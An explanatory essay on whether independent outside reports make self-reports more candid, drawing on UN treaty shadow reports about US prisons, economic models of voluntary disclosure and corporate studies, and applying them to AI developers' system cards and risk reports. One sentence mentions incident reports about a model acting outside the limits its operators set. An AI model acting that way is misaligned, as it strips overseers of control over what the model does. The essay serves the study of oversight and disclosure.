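# Do independent outside reports make self-reporting more candid? The evidence and its bearing on AI developers' safety disclosures

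## What is a candid self-report, and how can candour be measured?

Regulators often rely on reports from the parties they regulate. States report to United Nations committees on how they comply with human rights treaties, factories report their emissions, taxpayers declare their income, and AI developers publish accounts of what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The reporting party usually knows more than anyone else and has something to lose by disclosing everything. A common remedy is to get a second account from someone independent. Evidence on whether this makes the first account more candid comes from fields as different as treaty monitoring and pollution control.

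Two documents about American prisons illustrate what can be compared. In August 2013 the United States government sent a periodic report to the Committee against Torture, the treaty body (a committee of experts) that reviews how states carry out the Convention against Torture. The committee had asked what the government was doing about prolonged isolation in its super-maximum security prisons. The government quoted its own 2011 letter: "there is no systematic use of solitary confinement in the United States". It also defended the regime at the Administrative Maximum Facility (ADX) in Colorado, the highest-security federal prison. The government conceded that most prisoners there spend most of the day in individual cells, but said that they can talk to their neighbours, that staff visit them on weekdays, and that they may have social visits and telephone calls. It did not say how many prisoners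 live this way.

The second document is *United States' Compliance with the Convention Against Torture* (2014), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy organisation that wants governments to ban prolonged solitary confinement. The ACLU responded to the same sentence with figures. Citing a federal audit, it wrote that 435 prisoners at ADX and another 377 elsewhere in the federal system were alone in their cells for around 23 hours a day. It also cited a psychiatrist's opinion that conditions at ADX were likely to make existing mental illness worse. The psychiatrist had given that opinion in support of prisoners who were suing the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which runs ADX.

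The ACLU's figures come from *Bureau of Prisons* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found about 435 people at ADX in what they said was "commonly referred to as solitary confinement". A footnote records the bureau's position that it holds nobody in solitary confinement, because staff interact with the inmates who live in single cells. The two sides were therefore disputing a definition at least as much as a fact. The number of federal prisoners in solitary is zero by the bureau's definition and 812 by the ACLU's. Counting all inmates in segregated housing, whether alone or with a cellmate, gives about 12,460, or 7 percent of the population of bureau-run prisons.

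The government's sentence is therefore hard to call a lie. But GAO had published its count in May 2013, three months before the government filed its report, and a committee member who read only the government's answer would not have learned about the count.

### Terms

A *self-report* is an account that a regulated party gives of its own conduct, risks or failures. An *outside report* is an account of the same matter by someone the reporting party does not control. A *shadow report* is an outside report that a civil society group submits to a treaty body alongside the state's official report. According to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains activists to use the UN system, anyone may send a treaty body information for a country review, including individuals, non-governmental organisations, and national human rights institutions, which are set up by states but formally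 independent of them. An *audit* is a narrower kind of outside report, a structured check of a party's records, conduct or claims against a stated standard. GAO's auditors followed published government auditing standards, visited six federal prisons, and read 61 inmates' case files and 45 of the bureau's own monitoring reports. The ACLU's lawyers did not have to follow such standards and could choose the strongest material they found.

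Self-reports and outside reports are not always separate. ISHR gives the example of South Africa, whose government consulted civil society groups on its first report to the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights and said it had included their comments in the final draft. If a frank passage in such a report began as an outsider's comment, it is unclear whether it shows the government's candour or the outsider's. Similarly, GAO is independent of the executive branch, which wrote the treaty report, but to a committee in Geneva both are parts of the same state.

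*Candour* is the share of the unfavourable facts known to its author that a self-report states, with grave facts weighing more than trivial ones. A mistake made in ignorance makes a report less accurate but not less candid. A report can also be entirely true and still lack candour if its author includes the favourable facts and leaves out the unfavourable ones, a practice called *selective disclosure*. Right to Education, an advocacy group, claims that governments' treaty reports often stress progress and play down violations. The American prison report fits this description, but one case can't show that the practice is common, and the claim comes from the side that promotes shadow reports.

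Under this definition, a party that prefers not to investigate can write a perfectly candid report with very little in it, so a regulator who cares about risk will want more than candour. For example, GAO found that the Bureau of Prisons had never assessed how long-term segregation affects inmates, so the bureau had no results to withhold.

### Candour, accuracy and conduct

When people ask whether outside reporting "works", they may be asking whether the self-report becomes more candid, whether the outside report is accurate, or whether the party behaves better afterwards. The prison case shows how much the answers to these questions can differ.

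The ACLU's ADX figure matches GAO's, so the ACLU is accurate where GAO's text allows a check. The overall numbers give little sign of a change in conduct. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2024) puts the number of federal prisoners in restrictive housing in October 2023 at about 12,000, or 8 percent of the population, against 12,460 and 7 percent a decade earlier. Neither comparison tests whether the shadow report made the government more candid. To test that, a researcher would have to compare the government's next report to the committee with its 2013 report, and ask whether it now gave a number and whether it would have given one without the shadow report.

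Studies of that kind are rare, and much of the evidence cited for the effect of outside reports on candour measures one of the other outcomes. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons used states' reports to the Committee against Torture to study how widespread torture and inhumane treatment were. They argue that the reporting process gives people at home information they can use to press their government to comply. In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) start from research that associates reporting with better rights practices and look for the mechanism behind it. These findings are about conduct, which can change separately from candour. A government could torture less without writing more frankly about the torture that remains, or admit to more torture without changing what it does. Research on auditors often tests whether the auditor told the truth,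 so it concerns the accuracy of the outside report.

The outcomes also interfere with one another. If a party's conduct improves, its reports will contain fewer admissions because it has less to admit, and a careless reader may mistake this for a loss of candour.

### Ways to measure candour

Outsiders can read the fraction's numerator but not its denominator, because they don't know everything the author knows. Researchers therefore have to substitute something for the denominator.

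The easiest method is to code the text. The researcher writes rules for what counts as an admitted shortcoming, has two or more people apply them separately to each report, checks how often the coders agree, and compares the scores across reports or over time. Creamer and Simmons have built related data on the quality and responsiveness of states' treaty reports. Researchers can code any document without access to its author, but the scores don't account for how many failings there were to admit. A party that admits ten of its twelve failings gets the same score as one that admits ten of two hundred.

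A coder can also give a government credit for disclosing another authority's failings. In its answer on solitary confinement, the American government volunteered that its Justice Department had found the prolonged isolation of mentally ill prisoners in a Pennsylvania state prison to be unconstitutional. Any sensible coding scheme would count this as a serious admission, but the same answer gave no figures for the federal government's own prisons. The ACLU pointed out that the statute the department uses to sue over such conditions does not let it investigate federal prisons.

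A more demanding method compares the figures in a self-report with an independent measurement of the same quantity. If a factory declares 50 tonnes of a pollutant and an independent monitor records 80, the 30-tonne gap may be concealment. This method comes closest to measuring candour as defined, because the independent figure stands in for part of the denominator. It works only if both sides measure the same thing over the same period, and the dispute over the word "solitary" shows how easily they can fail to do so. It also requires the party to commit itself to a number, which the American government did not do.

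The independent figure may also be less independent than it looks, because GAO took its population data from the Bureau of Prisons. GAO judged the data reliable enough to use after interviewing the officials who maintained them and looking for obvious errors. If the bureau had miscounted in a way that these checks missed, the audit would have repeated the mistake.

Even a real gap does not prove that anyone held something back, because the author may not have known the true figure. The audit gives unusually clear evidence that the bureau knew, since the bureau had supplied the data, commented on GAO's findings before publication and agreed with its recommendations. But the bureau belongs to the Justice Department, and the State Department wrote the treaty report. People in an institution seldom all know the same things, so a report can leave out what only another part of the institution knew.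 The same problem arises at a company when the staff who write a public document are not the ones who ran the tests.

A third approach counts the incidents that a party reports. These counts are easy to collect and to plot over time, but they depend on both how many incidents occur and what share of them the party reports. The count alone cannot separate the two. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents one year and 60 the next. If 100 incidents occurred in each year, the share it reported rose from 40 to 60 percent, and it deserves credit. If it reported 40 percent in both years, the number of incidents rose from 100 to 150 and its candour did not change. A regulator who punishes a company for the higher count gives every company she supervises a reason to report a smaller share of its incidents.

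It is also uncertain what should count as an incident. In the same 2013 report, the American government wrote that internal investigators at its immigration enforcement agency had received 304 allegations of assault or excessive force in three fiscal years, finished investigating 286 of them, and substantiated 13. A reader could take either 304 or 13 as the measure of the problem. The low figure may reflect false allegations or investigators who were slow to believe detainees, and the numbers don't favour either explanation. Changes in how incidents are counted can also affect the totals. The government explained elsewhere in the report that its national survey of crime victims had seemed to show a sharp rise in rape and sexual assault between 2006 and 2007, which statisticians traced to a change in the survey's method.

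Researchers can therefore use an incident count to assess candour only if they also have a separate estimate of *N*, such as one from hospital records for injuries or an outsider's log of the same events. This again means comparing a self-report with an independent measurement.

### What AI developers publish, and who else writes about them

As of late 2026, the large AI developers publish several kinds of self-report, partly voluntarily and partly because new laws require it. A *system card* is published with a new model and describes its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. A *safety framework* states in advance which capabilities the developer would consider dangerous and what it commits to do when a model reaches them. A *risk report* gives the developer's overall judgement of how much danger its models pose at a given time, with the argument for that judgement. An *incident report*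 describes a particular event, such as a security breach, a campaign of misuse, or a model acting outside the limits its operators had set.

The measures of candour suit some of these documents better than others. System cards contain test scores, which an outsider can in principle check by rerunning the tests. Incident reports can be counted, though counts have their usual difficulties. A risk report consists largely of judgement, so a researcher can code it for admitted weaknesses but will find few numbers to check. A safety framework is mostly a set of promises, so the natural test is whether the developer kept them.

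Several kinds of outsider write about the same models and events. *Third-party evaluators* are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety claims, often with access the developer has granted. Government institutes run their own tests. Academics probe released models, civil society groups grade developers' documents, and journalists publish what employees tell them. A company attacked by an AI system may publish its own account of the attack, and rival developers sometimes comment on each other's models. These outsiders differ a good deal in what they want, how much they can see and how far they depend on the developer's goodwill, and evidence from other fields suggests that these differences matter.

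Without any of them, a reader has little evidence for judging whether a developer's report is candid. She can use the model that the developer sells, but the developer may have run its most important tests on an earlier version, or with the safeguards switched off. The training data, the logs of internal use and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) are usually private. Developers also have good reason to withhold the details of some tests, since publishing a full set of questions about making a pathogen would be dangerous. A system card contains only the results that the developer chose to include, so if its staff ran forty tests and described thirty, the document may contain no sign of the other ten. A low score on a dangerous task can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard to bring it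 out. GAO's auditors could visit the prisons and pull inmates' files, but the public has no equivalent way to check most of what a developer writes about its own models.

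## Why might an outside report make a party say more, or say less?

A party that reports on itself can disclose everything it knows, disclose only the favourable part, or say nothing. Economists have modelled this choice mostly for companies, whose share prices show how investors react to a statement or to silence. They start from an argument that a sceptical audience will get a candid account even without an outside report. Much of the later work examines why that argument fails. An outside report can remove some of the reasons it fails, but can also give a party new reasons to keep quiet.

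### Silence as bad news

Suppose ten firms have safety scores from 1 to 10, one firm to each score. Every firm can prove its score at no cost. Buyers know the range of scores but not which firm has which. If nobody publishes, buyers value every firm at the average, 5.5, so the firms that score 6 or more gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers know that a silent firm scores between 1 and 5 and value it at 3, so the firms that score 4 and 5 also gain by publishing. The average among silent firms then falls to 2, the firm that scores 3 publishes, and the firm that scores 2 follows. Only the firm with the lowest score stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is 1.

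This is the *unravelling* argument. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, trace the literature on voluntary disclosure back to Grossman (1981), Milgrom (1981) and Dye (1985). Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, cite a later version by Milgrom and Roberts, in which a reader gets full disclosure by assuming the worst about anything a firm leaves out. If treaty reporting worked this way, the Committee against Torture would have taken the American government's failure to say how many prisoners were in isolation as an admission that the number was embarrassing.

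The argument fails if any of several assumptions is false. One is that disclosure costs nothing. If proof costs 2 in the example above, the process stops with the five lowest-scoring firms still silent, because even the best of them would gain nothing by paying for it. Real disclosure has such costs, since staff have to gather and check the figures, and the figures may help a competitor or a plaintiff.

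Another assumption, which Dye's model drops, is that readers know the party has the information. If some firms don't know their own scores, a firm with a bad score can keep quiet and pass for one of them. A reader who assumed the worst about every silent firm would be wrong about those that don't know their scores. For self-reports on safety, this seems the most important assumption to fail, since readers of a system card can't tell whether a developer withheld a test or never ran it.

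The argument also assumes that parties cannot lie. Frenkel and colleagues defend this assumption for companies by arguing that a lie would be severely punished or that readers could easily check the statement. The assumption is weaker for a government reporting to a treaty body, because the models don't account for statements that depend on a contested definition, as the American statement on solitary confinement did.

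An outsider can help with each of these problems. It can do the work of gathering the facts, show that the party knew them, or make a false statement dangerous for the party. But the party will adjust to the outsider, and may say more or less as a result.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm has one achievement and one fault to report. It gains 4 from good publicity and loses *c* by admitting the fault. If it reports only the achievement, an outsider exposes the omission with probability *q*, and the firm then loses 10. The firm therefore gains 4 − 10*q* on average from reporting only the achievement, 4 − *c* from reporting both, and 0 from staying silent.

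A firm with a minor fault (*c* = 2) gains 2 from full disclosure, which is more than it gets from silence, so it only has to decide whether to hide the fault. It hides the fault while 4 − 10*q* is greater than 2, and discloses it once *q* exceeds 0.2. A firm with a grave fault (*c* = 6) loses 2 from full disclosure, so it prefers silence to candor. It makes the one-sided statement until *q* reaches 0.4, and beyond that it says nothing. Raising *q* further cannot make it candid, because a firm that claims nothing cannot be exposed for a one-sided claim.

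The result changes if silence is also penalized. With any penalty above 2, full disclosure becomes the better of the two safe options for the firm with the grave fault, and the firm becomes candid once *q* exceeds 0.6. The table uses a penalty of 3.

| Chance of exposure (*q*) | Payoff of a one-sided statement | Minor fault (*c* = 2) | Grave fault (*c* = 6) | Grave fault, silence costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
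| 0.1 | 3 | one-sided | one-sided | one-sided |
| 0.3 | 1 | full disclosure | one-sided | one-sided |
| 0.5 | −1 | full disclosure | silence | one-sided |
| 0.7 | −3 | full disclosure | silence | full disclosure |

At *q* = 0.5, the firm says nothing if silence carries no penalty. Adding the penalty makes matters worse in one respect, because the firm goes back to the one-sided statement. The chance of exposure is still too low to make candour worthwhile. A regulator who requires everyone to publish a report, but does little to check what the reports leave out, may get this result.

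The regulator can also reduce *c*. If the firm with the grave fault could admit it at a cost of 3 instead of 6, it would become candid at *q* = 0.3 without any penalty on silence. Lenient treatment of confessions need not encourage many more violations, by a familiar argument in the economics of law enforcement. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator detects one violation in ten. A violator who keeps quiet pays 10 on average. If the regulator accepts slightly less than 10 from anyone who confesses, a violator who cares only about average cost will confess, and breaking the rule will cost almost as much as it did before. The regulator can't be much more generous than that without weakening the deterrent. If an outside reporter raised the chance of detection to three in ten, the regulator could charge nearly 30 for a confession and such a violator would still confess.

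### Punishing one-sided claims

The example assumes a penalty for admitting a fault. Lyon and Maxwell derive that penalty from what the public already expects of the firm, and they conclude that activists may lead the better firms to stay silent.

Lyon and Maxwell wanted to explain why companies with real environmental achievements often hesitate to advertise them. They cite a researcher's interviews with managers, many of whom feared that stakeholders would find such publicity self-serving. Activists also seem to be harder on firms that claim virtue than on firms that do not. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, while they paid less attention to Exxon, which had loudly questioned climate change for years. Lyon and Maxwell use the word *greenwash* for selective disclosure about environmental or social performance. One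 of their examples, from an activists' list of offenders, is a cruise company that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment system but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships.

In their model, a firm has two activities. Each adds *u* to the firm's value if it succeeds, which happens with probability *r*, and a smaller amount *d* if it fails. Before she reports, the manager learns each activity's outcome with probability *θ*. She can prove what she knows or withhold it, but she cannot lie. Investors know *r* and *θ* and value the firm according to what she discloses. If she reports one success and nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If she is hiding a failure, the activist proves it with probability *α* and inflicts a cost *P*, for instance through a boycott. The activist never punishes a firm for failing or for keeping quiet.

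The manager has a difficult decision only when she knows of one success and one failure. (If she knows only of successes she reports them, and if she knows only of failures she says nothing.) Her choice depends on the ratio

η = *αP* / (*u* − *d*),

which is the expected penalty for hiding the failure divided by the most she could gain by hiding it. When η is zero she always reports the success alone. Something like this seems to have happened in a voluntary programme of the US Department of Energy. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Kim and Lyon on electric utilities that took part and reported reductions in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003, although their total emissions rose. The rules allowed a company to report on its successful projects and leave out the rest.

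When η is 1 or more, hiding the failure never pays, and the manager chooses between full disclosure and silence. She discloses everything if

*r* < 1 / (2 − *θ*)

and says nothing if *r* is higher. The public expects a firm with a low *r* to fail. News of a success improves its reputation a good deal, and admitting the failure costs little because investors had assumed something of the sort. Investors already expect a firm with a high *r* to succeed, so it gains little from reporting the success and loses a lot by admitting the failure.

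In Lyon and Maxwell's model, suppose the manager knows about half of the outcomes (*θ* = 0.5) and the activist is weak (η = 0.25). Firms with *r* below 0.25 then disclose everything, those between 0.40 and 0.86 report only the success, and those above about 0.94 say nothing. In the gaps between these ranges, firms choose at random between the neighbouring strategies. If the activist is stronger, with η at 1, no firm reports only its success. Firms with *r* below 0.67 disclose everything, and those above it say nothing. A firm with *r* = 0.5 therefore starts admitting its failure, while a firm with *r* = 0.8 stops reporting, so the public loses even the true statement about its success. Lyon and Maxwell write that firms like the second "clam up", and they advise activists who want more disclosure to target firms with poor prospects.

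The dividing line also depends on how much the firm knows about itself. If *θ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the line moves from 0.67 to 0.91, and many firms that would have kept quiet become candid. As *θ* approaches 1, all firms with mixed records disclose everything, as in the unravelling argument, because no reader will believe that a manager is silent out of ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments have a reason to promote environmental management systems (procedures by which a firm measures its own impacts), whether or not they reduce pollution.

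However, a firm in the model would not adopt a management system voluntarily. The system doesn't raise the firm's expected value beforehand, and if bad news arrives, the manager would rather be able to plead ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Delmas, who found that many American firms declined to adopt an international standard for these systems because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. As the previous section noted, a party can stay candid by not investigating. A firm in the model has reason to do this deliberately, and it has more reason when an outsider only compares statements with known facts.

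The timing of the outside check also matters. In the model, everybody eventually learns which activities failed. An activist who waited until then could not tell whether the manager had concealed a failure or had not known of it when she reported. He has to find out what she knew while she could still choose whether to disclose it.

Two features of the model limit how far it applies to regulated parties. First, a firm with only bad news discloses nothing, no matter how active the activist is, because it faces no penalty if it makes no claims. Laws that require a report can change this by making silence an offence. Second, the activist follows a fixed rule. Lyon and Maxwell chose this because they saw no consensus on what activists want, but a real campaign group might notice that its attacks were causing cleaner firms to stay silent and choose other targets.

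Some older studies found that firms with worse toxic emissions disclosed more about the environment, while another found that cleaner firms did. Lyon and Maxwell's model shows how both can be right. Cleaner firms more often have only good news, which they are happy to publish, but under pressure they are more likely to withhold a mixed record. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor guide to a firm's performance unless the researcher also measures the pressure on the firm.

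### When the outsider publishes the news itself

Lyon and Maxwell's activist acts only to punish. Many outsiders simply publish what they find, good or bad, and accuse nobody. Frenkel and colleagues use financial analysts as their main case, and they mention the press, regulators, suppliers and competitors as others. (Whether rivalry changes an outsider's incentives is a separate question, which they leave aside by assuming that the analyst always reports truthfully.)

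In this model, a manager may or may not learn the probability that a project, such as a drug in development or an exploratory oil well, will succeed. If she learns it, she can choose whether to disclose it. An analyst may also learn it and, if so, always publishes it. The share price is the firm's expected value given all public information. The manager discloses news that would put the share price above what investors would pay if neither she nor the analyst published anything, and she withholds worse news. Anything that raises the price investors would pay after silence therefore makes her disclose less.

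An analyst can raise or lower that price. It depends on this ratio:

*m* = P(analyst doesn't know | manager doesn't know) / P(analyst doesn't know | manager knows).

If *m* is above 1, the analyst tends to know what the manager knows. When neither publishes anything, investors reason that a manager with bad news would probably have been found out, so this one probably had no news. They are less suspicious of her silence, and she can hide more. The analyst therefore *crowds out* her disclosures. If *m* is below 1, the analyst tends to find things the manager doesn't know. Silence from both then makes it more likely that she knows something and is hiding it. The price after silence falls, so she discloses more, and the analyst *crowds in* disclosure.

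Suppose, as another illustration worked out from the paper's formulas, that the manager has news half the time and that the news is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Without an analyst, she discloses anything above 0.41. If half of what she knows leaks to an analyst who has no other source, she discloses only what is above 0.45. If the analyst instead learns half of the news she doesn't have and none of the news she does, she discloses anything above 0.37.

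An outside report can leave the public better informed even when it makes a party less candid. In the case of the leaks, the manager withholds 45 percent of her news instead of 41, but the analyst publishes half of what she withholds, so only about 22 percent stays hidden. Frenkel and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, more analyst coverage always makes prices more accurate and shares easier to trade, even when the firm says less. A researcher who scored only the manager's own statements would record a loss of candour and miss that investors had learned more.

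Which case is more common depends on the kind of fact. The paper suggests that an outsider is very unlikely to learn about clinical trials, drilling results or internal accounts before the manager does, so outside coverage of them should replace disclosure. Coverage of market conditions or new regulations could lead the manager to disclose more or less. The failings that a regulated party would most like to hide are often internal, so on this model, an outsider who publishes them without any consequence for the party would tend to make its self-report less candid.

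In an extension of their model, Frenkel and colleagues add a penalty, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, that the manager faces if the analyst publishes after she has kept quiet. The penalty rises with investors' belief that she knew all along. As a precaution, she therefore discloses some bad news that she would otherwise hide. However, Frenkel and colleagues show that no penalty of this kind makes her disclose everything. As managers become more candid, investors who see an analyst's report with no statement from the firm become more likely to think that the manager didn't know. This reduces the expected penalty, so a manager with very bad news can still gain by hiding it.

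If an analyst in the same illustration learns the news half the time, whether or not the manager has it, the manager's threshold is 0.41 when there is no penalty for concealment. The threshold drops to 0.30 if the penalty for proven concealment is 0.5, and to 0.08 if the penalty is 5, which is five times the value of a certain success. With a penalty of 50, it is still about 0.01.

This limit comes from doubt about what the manager knew. Under the paper's formula, the doubt disappears if the analyst can learn something only when the manager already knows it, because every outside report then proves that she knew. A large enough cost could then bring full disclosure. An investigator who works from a party's internal records therefore has an advantage over one who gathers the same facts independently. GAO's prison audit came close to this by using the bureau's own data, but an investigator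 who uses internal records depends on the party for access.

The predictions are less clear-cut when the outsider is unreliable. If the analyst sees only an imprecise version of the manager's news, Frenkel and colleagues find that the manager may disclose more after an outside report and less when there is none, so neither "crowding in" nor "crowding out" describes the effect. A later draft, *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), covers outside news that may be fake. If the accuracy of that news is correlated with whether the manager is informed, and she must decide what to disclose before seeing it, the model has no equilibrium in which she follows a fixed disclosure rule.

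### Evidence from companies

The theory does not settle whether an outside report makes a party say more or less. Threatening to expose one-sided claims should reduce them, but the party may either become more candid or say nothing. If an outsider only informs the public, the outsider's reports may replace the party's own disclosures. Researchers have tested parts of this theory on companies.

In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel examined 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage, to measure selective disclosure. Their measure is the difference between the share of a company's relevant environmental indicators for which it publishes worldwide figures and the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators represent.

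In their example, a railroad company has 27 relevant pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent, which makes it look open. If the five missing pollutants account for 49 percent of the damage, the published figures cover only 51 percent of it. The company's score for selective disclosure is the difference between the two shares, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published figures for only its most harmful pollutants would get a negative score. The method attempts to measure the fraction that defines candour, using an outside estimate of total damage as the denominator.

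In theory, cleaner companies might report more fully because they have less to hide, but dirtier companies might do so because they attract more scrutiny and have more to fear from getting caught. Marquis and Toffel found evidence for the second prediction. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they reported, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of transparency. The researchers measured this exposure partly by the number of environmental organisations per million people and the strength of civil liberties.

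This supports Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure reduces one-sided claims, and it fits their claim that the firms pressure makes candid are those with poor prospects. It doesn't settle whether pressure silences other firms, because a company that publishes nothing gets the same score, zero, as one that publishes everything. A firm that stopped making one-sided claims by going quiet would therefore count as having improved. Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the silent companies and got nearly identical results, so silent companies probably didn't produce the pattern. But this check can't show how many companies scrutiny silenced, because it excludes those companies.

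There are other reasons for caution. Nobody assigned scrutiny at random, and countries with many environmental groups differ from others in many ways. Trucost's estimates start from a company's revenue in each industry and that industry's typical emissions, so they reflect how clean a particular company is only imperfectly. Fear of exposure is also hard to separate from habit. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), a summary of the study in Work in Progress, credits both scrutiny by civil society and the spread of global norms. A company that reports fully because its peers do might continue even if outside scrutiny stopped.

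Lyon and Maxwell support their model with older findings, including Reid and Toffel's study of the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which investors press companies to publish their carbon emissions and their plans for managing them. After facing shareholder resolutions, firms in environmentally sensitive industries were more likely than other firms to disclose to the project. The model predicts an effect in this direction, but these investors were objecting to silence, which the activist in the model never punishes. The finding therefore fits the last column of the table above at least as well as it fits the model.

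Another case is the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Patten found that the major oil companies then doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Companies other than Exxon also expanded their coverage, which Lyon and Maxwell read as a response to greater scrutiny of the whole industry. The amount of space is a weak measure of candour, though, because a company could fill it with descriptions of its safety programme and leave out its near misses.

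The best evidence that outside information can replace disclosure comes from companies that lost analysts who published forecasts about them. *Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) studies the closure of 43 brokers' research departments between 2000 and 2008, which ended more than 4,000 company-analyst relationships. The brokers closed the departments because the economics of their own business had worsened, not because of anything the companies had done, so the comparison is much closer to an experiment than the environmental studies are.

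The researchers concentrated on companies that had previously issued earnings guidance (voluntary forecasts of their own profits). They matched 2,095 cases in which such a company lost an analyst with 2,095 similar cases in which a company did not, and compared the changes in the two groups. Companies that lost an analyst issued more guidance, and it was more timely and informative. Their shares had become harder to trade without moving the price, but a quarter later trading conditions had returned on average to near their earlier level. Companies responded only when the lost analyst had served ordinary investors rather than institutions exclusively, which suggests that managers were replacing information those investors had lost.

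Frenkel and colleagues read these results as support for crowding out. If companies say more when an analyst leaves, the analyst's work had been replacing some of the companies' own disclosure. In the researchers' model, this means analysts mostly uncover what managers already know. They cite two other studies of lost coverage with consistent results. In one, by Ellul and Panayides, trading conditions deteriorated less at companies that released more news after losing all their analysts.

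This may not carry over well to safety reports. A profit forecast may be good or bad news, and issuing one rarely means admitting a fault. The companies wanted investors to have the information because better-informed investors made their shares easier to trade. A factory or government that loses its critics has no comparable reason to publish the criticisms itself. A gap in outside information also doesn't seem to create a habit of disclosure where there was none. Companies with no history of issuing forecasts almost never began after losing an analyst. Only 57 did so in the following quarter, and shares in companies without that history became permanently harder to trade.

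## Do shadow reports make states' treaty reports more candid?

Treaty reporting is a good place to look for an effect of outside reports. Governments have reported on themselves to human rights committees since 1970, outside groups send the same committees their own accounts, and researchers have scored hundreds of the governments' reports for candour. Unlike the companies in the previous section, governments have a treaty obligation to report, so staying silent is a breach. But the committees can do very little to punish a government that fails to report or gives a one-sided account, so most of the pressure to be candid has to come from embarrassment at home or abroad.

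### The review cycle

Each of the nine core UN human rights treaties has a committee, called a treaty body, of 10 to 23 unpaid members elected by the member states. Creamer and Simmons describe the review process in *The Proof Is in the Process*. The government first submits a report, due every two to five years depending on the treaty. The committee may then send the government a list of issues, which are written questions to prepare for. Civil society groups and some national human rights institutions submit shadow reports, which the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights posts on its website.

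A government delegation then travels to Geneva and answers questions in two or three sessions of three hours each. Committee members who act as rapporteurs for the country point out missing information, conflicts between its laws and the treaty, and earlier recommendations on which they see no progress. Other members also ask questions. Afterwards the committee publishes its *concluding observations*, an assessment with recommendations that most commentators consider legally non-binding. The government should respond to them in its next report.

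Some committees now offer a simplified procedure in which they send their questions before the government has written anything, and the government's written answers count as its report. The United States used this procedure for its 2013 report.

Governments often submit their reports late or not at all. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, counted 506 reports that fell due under the Convention against Torture between 1988 and January 2012. Governments submitted 313 of them, only 19 by the deadline and 65 more than five years late. The committee agreed to accept another 23 as parts of combined reports or as partial information, and the remaining 170 never came. A group that contradicts a government's report may therefore wait many years for the next one, and a different government may write it.

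### How outside groups gained a place

In 1956, well before any of these treaties existed, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked states to report on human rights every three years. Half of the member states replied in the first round and over 80 percent in the second, but the UN's Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review. In 1962 the Council invited non-governmental organisations with consultative status, a form of accreditation, to submit their own views and observations. Creamer and Simmons trace shadow reporting to this invitation.

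The 1965 convention on racial discrimination was the first major UN human rights treaty to set up a committee to review reports. During the negotiations, Costa Rica proposed inviting what people now call shadow reports. Some states, reluctant to give private actors a role in a treaty, objected to letting civil society groups start proceedings.

For a long time, states faced few consequences for evasive reports. During the 1980s, a Soviet-led bloc of members prevented the committees from judging individual states, and the committees began to do so only after the Cold War. Around the same time, members became more willing to confront delegations with what outsiders had written. They often avoided accusing states themselves by citing an allegation from a non-governmental organisation or the US State Department and asking the delegation to comment. The Committee against Torture questioned Argentina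 in this way in 1992.

The UN human rights office has posted shadow reports reliably since about 2007, or 2009 for the children's convention. Committees have also begun to consider outside reports when a government fails to submit its own, so a government that does not take part now leaves its critics as the committee's main source. In the previous section's theory, by contrast, a party with a grave fault could escape exposure by saying nothing.

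### When a shadow report could have an effect

Under the standard procedure, a shadow report often responds to a government report that has already been filed, so it can't change what that report says. In those cases, shadow reports can increase candor only if the government writes more candidly because it expects to be contradicted, or if the criticism leads it to be more candid in its next report.

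Anticipation is plausible because committee members have few ways to check a report themselves, so the chance of exposure depends heavily on outsiders, and officials presumably know this. A government that knows local groups are documenting deaths in custody may prefer to mention the deaths first and describe what it is doing about them.

This requires exposure to hurt the government in some way. Creamer and Simmons searched Latin American newspapers for articles about reviews under the torture and women's rights conventions. Coverage peaked in the year of the review and was still higher the year after than it had been before. Many articles criticised the government. Voters can therefore learn when their government's report is contradicted in Geneva. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America partly because it has active civil society groups and some press freedom, so the result may not hold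 for more closed countries.

Shadow reports can usually affect a state's next report only through the committee. After Ecuador reported to the Committee against Torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence submitted an account of ill-treatment in detention that conflicted with the government's. The committee took up the inconsistencies in its concluding observations, so Ecuador would have had to address them in its next report or visibly ignore them. Argentine groups told the committee on women's rights that male prison staff were abusing women prisoners, a problem the government's report had scarcely mentioned. Neither example shows whether the government's next report was more candid.

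Under the simplified procedure, a committee sends questions before the government starts writing its report, so outsiders who influence those questions can influence the report within the same cycle.

Outsiders may also contribute to the government's draft. Caparas, an advocate for non-governmental organisations, argues in *From the rights-based perspective* that they put some pressure on states "to be truthful and candid". He also warns them about being consulted, because government delegates like to announce that such groups contributed to the official report, which implies that the government left nothing unpleasant out. A statement that the government consulted its critics is therefore weak evidence of candour.

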